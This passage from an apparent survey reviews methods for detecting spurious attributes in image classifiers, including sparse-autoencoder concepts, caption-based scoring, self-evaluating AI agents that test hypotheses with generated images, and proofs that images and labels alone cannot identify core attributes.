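On Waterbirds and CelebA, the ten test images that most strongly activated a bias concept in *ConceptScope* all contained the known spurious attribute, a result two earlier methods also achieved. On NICO++, where objects appear in different surroundings, 73–74% of the retrieved images contained it, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. Choi and Lim also applied *ConceptScope* to ordinary datasets and found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class, such as necklaces on mannequins and New York City for ice rinks. The rule for identifying these concepts uses the data but not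 the classifier that a developer wants to check, so it proposes and judges attributes but does not show that the classifier relies on them.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, start from the classifier's weights. They study vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together over many layers. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its units use the input to one layer to predict the output of that layer and later ones. The transcoder's learned weights therefore show how strongly one unit tends to activate another, whatever the image. They multiply this strength by the share of images in which both units are active to get the weight of the connection, and call the network of connections a concept circuit.

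To find spurious concepts for a class, the program takes the unit with the most influence on the class score. For each unit that feeds into it, the program compares the weight of the connection with how often the two are active together in pictures of the class:

| | Rarely active together | Often active together |
|---|---|---|
| High weight | Spurious | Causal |
| Low weight | No label | Non-discriminative |

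The reasoning is that a classifier should not depend heavily on something that seldom appears with the object. This is almost the reverse of *ConceptScope*'s rule, under which a context concept must be common to count as a bias. A lake behind 95% of waterbirds could therefore be a bias under *ConceptScope*'s rule but causal under this one. To reduce the risk of treating such a background as causal, Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three datasets when they count how often units are active together.

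They show results for two classes. The rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and feeders for hummingbirds, both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found by hand. The rule has no numerical cut-off for "high" or "low". A person also has to look at pictures to learn that a unit stands for graffiti.

The evidence that the connections matter to the classifier is better. When Chen and colleagues disabled the ten concepts with the heaviest connections for a class, CLIP's accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random concepts did not lower it. They also used circuits to repair a Waterbirds classifier, raising its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. But they first sorted the training images by background, so this experiment does not test whether the method could have discovered the background.

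### Correcting a mistake to see what changes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use a classifier's mistakes to identify spurious concepts. They need a trained classifier and a set of held-out images with class labels, but no labels for attributes. It works as follows:

1. For each class, cut the images that the classifier assigns to it into patches, and factorise the classifier's activations on these patches. This describes each activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns, the concepts, in amounts that cannot be negative. They used ten concepts per class on Waterbirds.
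2. For each misclassified image, move its activations a in the direction that reduces the error: a′ = a − d · ∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the error and d sets the size of the step. The classifier itself does not change.
3. Record which concepts the step switched on or off.
4. Score each concept by S = ½(E_FN + E_FP). E_FN covers images of the class that the classifier missed, and is the share in which the step switched the concept on minus the share in which it switched it off. E_FP covers images it wrongly assigned to the class, and is the share switched off minus the share switched on.

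When the classifier mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the easiest correction is to add "sea", because the bird's features are already in the picture. When it mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the easiest correction is to remove "sea". If the correction step adds "sea" in 70% of the first kind of error and removes it in 50% of the second, and never makes the opposite change in either, the score is 0.6.

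On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 consisted mostly of background, so Vitry and colleagues used that value as the threshold. They could choose it because they already knew that the background was the spurious attribute. They then suppressed the concepts above the threshold at inference, without retraining the classifier. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

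They used the same settings on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The concepts they suppressed hardly matched gender, the known spurious attribute, averaging 0.163 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.124 for other concepts. Judging by its most activating patches, one of the concepts for "blond" appeared to be the shape and length of the hair. This could be a spurious attribute that nobody had labelled, or a stand-in for gender that is visible in a small patch. The result for random concepts, 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9, was too variable to rule out luck.

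The method depends on having enough mistakes to analyse. If the held-out images contain no waterbirds on land, the classifier may make hardly any.

### A language model as the labeller

These methods replace the person's judgement with arithmetic. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the crowd workers' job to a language model. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and its test case is the chest drain.

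The researchers made the problem as hard as possible for statistical methods by using training data in which a drain predicted the label perfectly. Of the 1,152 X-rays, half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the embeddings of an X-ray network and kept the 120 features that best separated the two halves. Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature highlights and scored it from 0 to 10. Unlike some other agents, it worked only from the features and did not run experiments on a classifier.

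The researchers tried two sets of instructions. The first was to judge whether a feature marks a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. This amounts to an expert naming the attribute in advance. The second was to judge whether a feature marks something that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 features scored at least 8. Besides drains, these included heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and black strips along its edges. The second set is the better test of discovery, although it also mentioned medical equipment.

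Fel and colleagues checked the agent's choices against a direction in the network that they had computed from drain labels. They used the selected features to pick pairs of X-rays with high and low scores, and derived eight directions from the differences. For both sets of instructions, these directions together captured about 98% of the length of the labelled drain direction. Someone with only the agent's scores could therefore have recovered most of what distinguishes drains in this network.

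They then trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on these directions. Standard training reached 33.3% accuracy in the worst group, and training on data with balanced groups reached 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty, applied to the agent's directions, matched or exceeded that 56.0%.

The experiment still used drain labels in two places. The researchers derived the directions from equal numbers of X-rays with and without drains, and they tuned the settings on a validation set grouped by whether a drain was present. The test set was also small, with 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

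### How well the features match human concepts

All of this assumes that an attribute such as a drain has its own feature, or a few. If the autoencoder spreads the attribute over many units, a labeller may not recognise it in any of them.

Choi and Lim tested their units on six datasets in which people had labelled objects, textures, backgrounds and other attributes. For each attribute, they picked the unit that predicted it best in the training data and measured its F1 score on new images. (F1 combines the share of flagged images that have the attribute with the share of images with the attribute that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) The average was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better of two models that describe images in words. The units scored higher on objects (0.83) and the backgrounds in Waterbirds (0.78) than on textures (0.57) and facial emotions (0.55).

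A stricter test gave a less favourable result. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used detailed labels for birds, such as breast pattern, and labels for everyday objects to test four types of autoencoder. For every type, matching each attribute to a combination of up to three units worked better than matching it to one. "Striped belly", for example, might be split between a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies. Someone who labelled these units separately might not realise that the classifier was using the combination.

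Even with combinations, all the autoencoders scored well below simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings with the human labels. So the embeddings contained attribute information that the autoencoders did not isolate.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether the matched units respond to the attribute itself or to something that accompanies it. They edited images to make pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's breast is plain or spotted, and recorded whether the matched units switched on and off accordingly. Larger autoencoders sometimes did worse on this test. For one common type, the match with the bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 units, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A unit can therefore match an attribute's labels closely and still fail to respond when only that attribute changes, the same error a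 classifier makes when it relies on a spurious attribute.

The largest autoencoder that Klotz and colleagues tested had 4,096 units, a third as many as the one for chest X-rays. They recommend moderate sizes, but they trained on different kinds of images, so it is unclear whether the problem gets worse for X-rays at the larger size. Their tests also cover only attributes that people had already labelled, so they cannot measure how well autoencoders represent attributes that nobody has thought of.

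## Proposing and testing attributes with language models and AI agents

Labelling the features inside a network requires access to the network and a way to work out what each feature stands for. A developer can avoid both problems by having AI systems describe the images in words instead. A captioning model, which writes a short description of a picture, can describe a whole training set without a prepared list like the concept bank in *Discover and Cure*. A language model can then turn the descriptions into hypotheses about the classifier, and an AI agent can test them by experiment, so together these systems could do the naming and testing that people used to do.

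### Captions as a source of candidates

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, find and rank candidates in three steps:

1. A vision-language model describes every training image.
2. A program takes the nouns and adjectives from each description as candidate attributes. For a green vase on a wooden table, these include "green", "vase", "wooden" and "table".
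3. For each class and each candidate, the program compares the classifier's accuracy on images of the class with and without the attribute.

The score is

tanh | ln (A₁ / A₀) |,

where A₁ is the accuracy on images whose descriptions mention the attribute and A₀ is the accuracy on the others. The vertical bars remove the sign of the logarithm, and tanh compresses the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of waterbirds when the description mentions water and 60% when it doesn't. The ratio is 1.58, its logarithm is 0.46, and the score is about 0.43. Equal accuracies would give zero. Because the score depends on the ratio, a fall from 20% to 10% gets 0.60, more than the fall from 95% to 60%.

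*Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, explains that they ignore the sign because an attribute that lowers accuracy, as "bamboo" might for waterbirds, also reveals a weakness in the classifier. They set the score to zero when every image of a class has the attribute, since such an attribute is probably the object itself. A lake behind every waterbird would therefore score zero too.

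### Other causes of a gap in accuracy

A high score does not prove that the classifier relies on the attribute. Suppose the descriptions of some waterbirds include the word "distant". The classifier will probably recognise fewer of these birds because they are small in the picture, so "distant" will get a high score. "Beak" could also score highly, either because captions mention beaks mainly in close-ups, which are easy to classify, or because the classifier uses beaks, which are a core attribute. The two accuracies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

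A low score can also be misleading. Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy on the training images, but Creager and colleagues found that a fully trained network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Such a network would score zero for every attribute, even if it relied heavily on the background.

Vision-language models sometimes use the wrong word for an attribute. A model may describe a red-and-green background as a "Christmas tree", or a lemon on a tree as a "yellow bird". Zheng and colleagues still consider such words useful, because the images that share a word look alike, which is enough for retraining a classifier. But a person who read only the list of words would be misled about what the images show.

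In *MAVias* (Sarridis et al., 2025), an image-tagging model lists what the pictures contain. A language model then removes the tags that define the class, and the remaining tags count as potential biases. For birds, it would presumably remove "beak" and keep "distant".

### Keywords from a classifier's mistakes

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduces Bias-to-Text, a method that captions only the images a classifier gets wrong. It extracts common keywords from these captions for each class and checks them with CLIP. A keyword's score is its average similarity to the misclassified images of the class minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones. A word like "bird" fits both sets equally well, so its score is close to zero.

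| Class | Keywords and their scores |
|---|---|
| Waterbird | bamboo forest (3.61), bamboo (2.85), forest (2.27), bird (−0.09) |
| Landbird | seagull (3.10), beach (2.45), water (1.51), lake (1.25) |
| Blond | man (1.06), player (0.35), face (−0.28), actress (−1.63) |

The keywords describe the images the classifier gets wrong, which is why "forest" appears under waterbirds. They match the known spurious attributes well. When Kim and colleagues used the high-scoring keywords to mark the training images and then trained with Group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.7%, compared with 89.9% using the true groups and 62.6% with standard training.

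The top keyword for the misclassified landbirds, "seagull", must be wrong, because gulls are waterbirds. The captioning model presumably wrote "seagull" because the bird was on a beach, the same mistake that the classifier made. The error did no harm here, since "beach" and "water" were also on the list, but it shows that a captioning model can rely on the same spurious correlation it is supposed to expose.

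Kim and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet. It returned the keyword "flower" for images of ants that the classifier had mistaken for bees, which suggests that the classifier associates flowers with bees. It also returned "bee" for images labelled "fly", but those images showed bees and the labels were wrong. Someone has to look at the images to tell a spurious association from a labelling error, and Kim and colleagues say they want to assist people rather than fully automate the discovery. They also warn that captioning models trained on web images may describe medical and satellite images poorly.

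### Finding associations without labels

Unlike Bias-to-Text, *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need class labels or examples of a model's mistakes. It studies models such as CLIP that rank images by how well they match a text query. Its program captions a collection of images, for example of people, and extracts the objects and descriptions the captions mention. It then compares how often each one occurs among the images the model ranks highest with how often it occurs in the whole collection.

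For the query "person", smiling people were 12.3 percentage points more common among the images that one model, AIMv2, ranked highest than in the whole collection. The researchers could check 15 such associations, across several models, on a second collection of faces. Fourteen had the same direction there, but some almost disappeared, such as an association with shirts that shrank from 6.1 points to 0.4.

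Parent and colleagues also answer the objection that the captioning model may be biased. Let t be the share of images with an attribute in which the caption mentions it, and f the share of images without the attribute in which the caption mentions it anyway. If the attribute's true share in a set of images is p, captions will mention it in a share f + (t − f)p of them on average. Subtracting this value for the whole collection from the value for the top images cancels the first f and leaves

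observed difference = (t − f) × true difference.

With t = 0.6 and f = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would show up as 10. The measured difference has the right sign on average whenever t is larger than f, even if the captions miss many cases.

The argument assumes that t and f are the same for the top images as for the rest. The "seagull" captions suggest how this could fail. If a captioning model mentions gulls more readily when an image shows a beach, and the model being examined ranks beach images highly, then gulls will seem over-represented among the top images even if they aren't.

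### Testing with generated images

All these scores compare sets of different pictures, which can differ in many ways at once. An experiment can change one attribute of a picture and leave the rest alone, so any change in the classifier's response must be caused by the edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues only had to paste a source tag onto a picture, but changing the season in a scene or the material of a table used to require skilled work. Image generators and editors can now make such changes from a written instruction.

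*UNBOX* uses generated images to search for descriptions that a classifier responds to. One language model criticises the current description using the classifier's latest scores, another rewrites it, and an image generator draws the result for the classifier to score. The search takes up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours per class. On Waterbirds, a vision-language model described the generated birds that received high scores, and the program counted the words in those descriptions. The counts yielded "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

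Those words are correct, but counting them is weak evidence that the classifier relies on what they describe. A generator will usually draw a duck on water, so "water" would be common in the descriptions even if the classifier did not use backgrounds. To test for reliance, the program would have to draw the same duck on grass.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA that can run such comparisons. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that writes short programs. These programs can query the classifier, retrieve the ImageNet pictures with the highest scores, generate and edit pictures, and summarise what several pictures have in common. Given a classifier and an object, the agent proceeds as follows:

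1. It examines the scores of some pictures and lists hypotheses, for example that a "suit" classifier prefers suits in offices.
2. It generates or edits pictures to test each hypothesis, for instance by changing the colour of a suit, and records the scores.
3. It revises the list and runs more experiments until it reaches a conclusion, which it states in one sentence.
4. In a self-evaluation, a separate copy of the language model writes 20 descriptions of new pictures based on that sentence. All of them include the object, but only ten include the attribute. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them.
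5. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent gets the pictures and scores back, forms new hypotheses and begins another round.

In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. In the self-evaluation, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting, so the agent pursued that explanation in the next round. Runs can last up to ten rounds, but most end after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

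The experiments in the second step provide stronger evidence than the self-evaluation in the fourth, because an edit allows two versions of the same picture to be compared. The self-evaluation compares two sets of new pictures, which may also differ in how large or how typical the object looks.

### 130 classifiers with a known answer

To measure how often the agent is right, Li and colleagues combined two existing models to make 130 classifiers that rely on known attributes. An object detector first looks for the object, such as a bird. If it finds none, the classifier returns a low random score. If it finds one, a second model checks for the attribute, such as a beach. The classifier returns the detector's score unchanged if the attribute is present and a reduced score if it is absent.

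A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the size of the reduction. Li and colleagues state that higher values mean stronger reliance, and their appendix shows accuracy falling as α rises, so 0.9 stands for strong reliance and 0.5 for weaker reliance. However, they also describe α as the factor that multiplies the score, which would make low values the strongest.

The attributes that the classifiers rely on fall into 18 categories, which include colours, materials, settings and the age or gender of the person with the object. Some classifiers are built to rely on an unlikely attribute, to test whether the agent can find one that its language model would not predict. For example, an apron classifier responds more strongly when a man wears the apron.

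### How well the agent did

The main measure is predictiveness. For each conclusion, Li and colleagues generated ten pictures that should score high if it was correct and ten that should score low, and counted how many did. They compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- a program that describes the highest-scoring pictures and runs no experiments
- an agent with the same tools and language model but no self-evaluation
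- the best of ten independent runs of that agent

SAIA's predictiveness generally rose from round to round, for both strong and weaker reliance, and ended above all three. It beat the best of ten runs, which suggests that self-evaluation helps more than extra attempts would.

Some of this advantage arises because SAIA uses almost the same measure to decide when to stop. A more independent test found a smaller difference. Another language model, GPT-4, was given the true description of each classifier and picked which of two conclusions was closer to it. When reliance was strong, GPT-4 picked SAIA's conclusion over each alternative 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

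Self-evaluation helped most clearly with ten additional classifiers that each relied on two attributes. Five gave a full score only when both attributes were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these, while the agent without self-evaluation found both in none. The other five gave a full score when either attribute was present, and SAIA found both in only one. For the bench classifier in this second group, SAIA concluded that traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings scored higher. This was close, since such benches are often wooden, but SAIA named neither attribute correctly.

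SAIA also did worse on the classifiers with unlikely preferences. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's expectations, which may limit the hypotheses it proposes and bias it towards evidence that confirms them. This weakness matters for detection because developers most need help finding the attributes that nobody expects.

### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and a YOLOv8 object detector trained for autonomous driving. The agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and detects people on bikes best from behind or at a 45-degree angle. To check these findings, the researchers also collected real pictures with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores.

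| Model and object | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in real pictures, which is reassuring because generated pictures might have affected the models in unusual ways. The sizes agree less well, since CLIP's differences shrink, almost to zero for wine glasses, while YOLOv8's grow. But the real pictures again compare different images. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may also be farther from the camera or partly hidden, which could explain some of the gap between 0.49 and 0.07. Photographs of one street with the crosswalk edited out would provide better evidence.

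### Edits that change too much or too little

This kind of experiment depends on how well the image is edited. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends that an altered image should ideally differ from the original in only one concept. The difference should also be large enough to see, because a faint pattern that resembles random noise can change a classifier's output without meaning anything to a person.

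*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured what happens when edits fall short of this. Alavi's program captions images that are difficult for the classifier and images that it classifies with high confidence. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters", and the program tests each one by editing images and measuring how much the classifier's score changes.

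Deciding how large a change in the score should count is difficult, because replacing a background alters most of the picture and may move the score even if the classifier doesn't rely on the background. Alavi first compared each edit with harmless changes such as flips and colour shifts. By that standard, the test confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, which performed the same operation without changing the attribute, for example by swapping one forest for another. It also confirmed 9 of 28 attributes that Alavi had already trained the classifier to ignore. When Alavi used the placebo edits as the comparison instead, both numbers fell to zero, and the test still confirmed every attribute it had found in the first round.

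The opposite problem, edits that change too little, was harder to fix. Alavi used an image editor to make the edits and a vision-language model to check them. The edits almost never damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the check actually changed the background from one kind to the other. Retraining on these images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 80.0%. Exact edits, made from the parts used to build the dataset, raised it to 93.5%, but with them the language model only had to match its hypotheses to a short list of possible operations, which is easier than inventing an edit.

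It is not surprising that the checking model let poor edits through. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests whether vision-language models notice that an essential part of an object is missing from an edited photograph. When asked directly, one model reported the part as not visible in only 29.4% of the edited images. Telling it to inspect the image carefully and step by step raised this to 45.6%. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) has a vision-language model list both the parts of an instruction that an editor failed to carry out and any visible changes that were not requested. This list covers both kinds of error, but the model that writes it may overlook the same things.

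Even a perfect edit can fail to reveal an attribute that the classifier uses if other attributes support the same prediction. Alavi trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial attributes, such as a coloured border, that all pointed to the label. Changing one attribute rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven still pointed to the original label. A test that counted changed predictions found no attributes in three of five runs, while a test that measured the change in score found all eight. Measuring the score would not have helped with SAIA's either-or classifiers, because a wooden bench keeps its full score when the beach is removed, so an agent would have to remove both attributes at once.

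Alavi concludes that the weak point is the image editor, not the discovery of hypotheses. SAIA's language model dates from 2024, so a newer one would probably propose better hypotheses and plan better experiments, but it would not by itself make the edits more accurate.

### Attributes that are hard to describe or draw

Image generators have their own associations. Li and colleagues noticed that theirs almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. If a classifier relies on men to recognise ties, such a generator hides that reliance because it produces almost no pictures of women for comparison. To test this, the researchers replaced "a person" with "a man" in SAIA's prompts at rates from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the reliance on men every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men. In another test, they blanked half of the prompts so that the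 generator drew something unrelated. In 80% of these trials, SAIA detected the problem and either changed its approach or disregarded the pictures.

The language model could name these attributes, and the generator could draw them when given the right words. The blue stripes that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on padded aeroplane pictures are easy to describe, but an agent that generates square pictures would never produce them by accident and might not request them. Zheng and colleagues expect captions to work less well in specialised fields where a slight change in an object's orientation matters.

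The hospital differences that Zech and colleagues found across the whole X-ray are even harder to propose and test. A captioning model would probably describe X-rays from two hospitals in the same words, and no one could tell an image editor what to change.

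## Can images and labels alone show which attribute is spurious?

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that images and labels are not enough in general to tell spurious attributes from core ones. This limits environment inference, which works from the training images and their labels, although in principle it could expose differences between hospitals' X-rays that nobody can describe.

### Two explanations for the same data

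Their example has a label and two attributes, which correspond to shape and colour in Colored MNIST. Over the whole training set, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced these data:

- **Shape is core.** The label follows the shape 75% of the time in both environments. Colour depends on the label and agrees with it in 80% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other.
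- **Colour is core.** The label follows the colour 85% of the time in both environments. Shape depends on the label and agrees with it in 80% of the images in one environment and 70% in the other.

In both processes, shape and colour are independent once the label is fixed, so their percentages multiply. For example, if shape is core, both attributes agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the images in the first environment. The table gives all the combinations, with the two environments mixed in equal parts.

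| | Both agree with label | Only shape agrees | Only colour agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is core, first environment | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Shape is core, second environment | 67.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| **Shape is core, mixed** | **63.75%** | **11.25%** | **21.25%** | **3.75%** |
| Colour is core, first environment | 68% | 12% | 17% | 3% |
| Colour is core, second environment | 59.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
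| **Colour is core, mixed** | **63.75%** | **11.25%** | **21.25%** | **3.75%** |

The two mixed rows are identical. Someone who knew which environment each image came from could tell the two processes apart by checking whether shape or colour agrees with the label equally often in both environments. Once the images are mixed, the images and labels alone cannot distinguish the processes, and collecting more images in the same way would not help.

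### The general result

Lin and colleagues proved that this problem extends beyond their example. For any mixture of environments in which the spurious attributes are related to the label, there is another process that generates the same images and labels but has a different set of core attributes, including at least one that was spurious in the original process.

The proof swaps the roles of the attributes. Suppose a process first draws a core attribute c, then a label y that depends on c, and then a spurious attribute s. The probability of any combination is

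P(c) · P(y | c) · P(s | y, c).

By the rules of probability, this equals

P(s) · P(y | s) · P(c | y, s),

which describes a process that draws s first, lets the label depend on s, and adds c last. The data are the same, but s is now the core attribute.

The theorem defines core attributes as the direct causes of the label. It also assumes that the attributes can be recovered from the image, so the difficulty does not lie in detecting them. Most importantly, it places no limit on which processes are plausible. A process in which the lake determines whether an image gets the label "waterbird" therefore counts as a possible explanation. That process may seem odd, but it would make sense if someone were sorting the pictures by habitat, as in the example from Steinmann and colleagues.

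In Waterbirds, the bird always matches the label, while the background matches only 95% of the time. Inferring from this that the bird is the core attribute requires assuming that the labels contain no errors. Even then, perfect agreement does not prove that an attribute is core. In the X-rays that Fel and colleagues used for training, the chest drain also matched every label.

### Colored MNIST and its mirror image

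To test the result, Lin and colleagues built a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the core attribute and shape is spurious. In both test sets the spurious attribute agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy.

| Method | Uses recorded environments | Colored MNIST (shape is core) | MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
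| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| *Learning from Failure* | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core attribute only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

The mixed training data for Colored MNIST and MCOLOR follow the same distribution, so a method that uses only images and labels should learn much the same classifier from either dataset. A classifier that used only shape would score about 75% on Colored MNIST and 10% on MCOLOR, while one that used only colour would score about 10% and 85%. Standard training evidently relied mostly on colour with both datasets, and EIIL mostly on shape.

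EIIL discards whatever its reference network relied on, which was colour in both datasets. Discarding colour was right for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR, and EIIL had no information to distinguish the two cases. IRM did well on both because it was given the environments.

### Easy attributes and strong attributes

Still, environment inference often works in practice, as it did on Waterbirds. Lin and colleagues attribute this to assumptions built into the methods, and ask researchers to state them openly. The most common assumption is that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core one, or has a stronger effect on the network.

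In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) accept the impossibility result and test when their method fails. XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an image from the other half, XRM often replaces the image's label with that wrong answer, so both networks rely increasingly on the easy attribute. Images that either network misclassifies at the end of training form one environment, and the rest form the other.

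They tried XRM, followed by Group DRO, on four versions of Colored MNIST. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Core attribute | Shape agrees with training labels | Colour agrees with training labels | Standard training | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helped whenever shape was the core attribute, even when shape predicted the label better than colour did. EIIL failed in that last case in the experiments by Creager and colleagues. XRM did harm whenever colour was core. Its effect depended on which attribute was easier to learn, and networks learn colour faster than shape.

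The assumption is therefore reasonable when a developer wants to recognise complicated objects and suspects simple cues such as backgrounds or tags. It is a poor assumption for a classifier that should judge whether fruit is ripe by its colour. It can also fail when the spurious attribute is no easier than the core one, as in some cases that Steinmann and colleagues cite.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, also object to treating simple attributes as spurious, because this fails if the task changes from naming digits to naming colours. They assume instead that a spurious attribute does harm only when it is strong enough to pull some images towards the wrong class. In their simplified model, the core attribute has strength 1, the spurious attribute has strength B, and the spurious attribute matches the label in a share ρ of the images. The images in which it doesn't match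 lie closer to the average of the wrong class when

B² · (2ρ − 1) > 1.

B has to exceed only 1.05 when the match is 95%, as in Waterbirds, but 1.41 when the match is 75%. A spurious attribute with a weaker correlation therefore has to be stronger before this method can find it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of similar form for when a network learns the spurious attribute faster than the core one early in training.

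This solves the problem of naming colours if the labels are correct, because no image would then have a colour that contradicts its label, and the method should leave colour alone. But in MCOLOR 15% of the labels contradict the colour, and the method cannot distinguish these images from the exceptions in Colored MNIST. In effect, it relies on an assumption about label errors instead of one about simplicity.

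### More than one spurious attribute

Even when the strongest attribute is spurious, splitting the data into environments may expose only that one. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) proved this in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* for two spurious attributes independent of each other within each class. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of bird pictures and a photographer's signature matches it in 80%. EIIL would put the pictures with matching backgrounds in one environment and the rest in the other. The signature would match the label 80% of the time in both, so an invariant learner would use it as if it were a core attribute.

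They also show that inferred environments should contain the classes in equal proportions. If waterbirds are common in one environment and rare in the other, an ambiguous bird shape is more likely to be a waterbird in the first, so even a core attribute looks unstable. On a dataset of sentence pairs, EIIL inferred two environments in which the ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 and 0.17.

### Information hidden in the validation set

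Some methods that seem to use only images and labels, including *Just Train Twice* and EIIL, also rely on group labels in the validation set. Pezeshki and colleagues report that without these labels, the worst-group accuracy of *Just Train Twice* falls from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 48.3% on CelebA. XRM needs no group labels because it chooses its settings by counting how many labels it has replaced, and it reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. It still relies on the assumption about easy attributes.

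Validation data can also supply the missing information more explicitly. Creager and colleagues suggest collecting validation images that show the kind of change expected in use, then choosing a reference network that does much worse on them than on the training data. A large gap is evidence that the network relies on something unstable, as EIIL needs it to.

### The same problem in graph data

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) reports a parallel result for graphs, which represent things like molecules as points joined by links. In its example, the core part of the graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are mixed, both parts disagree 20% of the time, so swapping them leaves the data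 unchanged.

They propose to rule out such cases by assuming that the two parts never predict the label equally well in any environment, and say this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. The assumption alone does not resolve it, because the counterexample satisfies the assumption: colour predicts the label better than shape in all four environments in the table of shape and colour above. Their method also needs an assistant network that is sensitive to changes between environments, a requirement much like EIIL's assumption about its reference network.

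### Time, place and other records

Lin and colleagues propose using extra information about each image, such as when or where someone took it. Their method, also called ZIN, does not require anyone to divide the images into environments. It learns a function that assigns images to environments using only this extra information, Z. At the same time, it trains a network to extract attributes Φ from the images and a classifier w to predict the labels from them. The quantity that it uses is

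R(w, Φ) + λ · Σₖ [ Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ) ].

R is the average error over all images, Rₖ is the error in environment k, and wₖ is a classifier trained for that environment alone. The bracket measures how much better a separate classifier could do with the same attributes. If the network extracts colour, and colour is more reliable in the morning than in the evening, separate morning and evening classifiers will do better than a shared one. The assignment function is trained to make the brackets large, while the network and the shared classifier are trained to make the whole quantity small.

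ZIN identifies the core attributes if Z meets two conditions:

- **It keeps core attributes stable.** Once the core attributes are known, Z gives no further information about the label.
- **It exposes every spurious attribute.** For each spurious attribute, some split based on Z changes how that attribute relates to the label.

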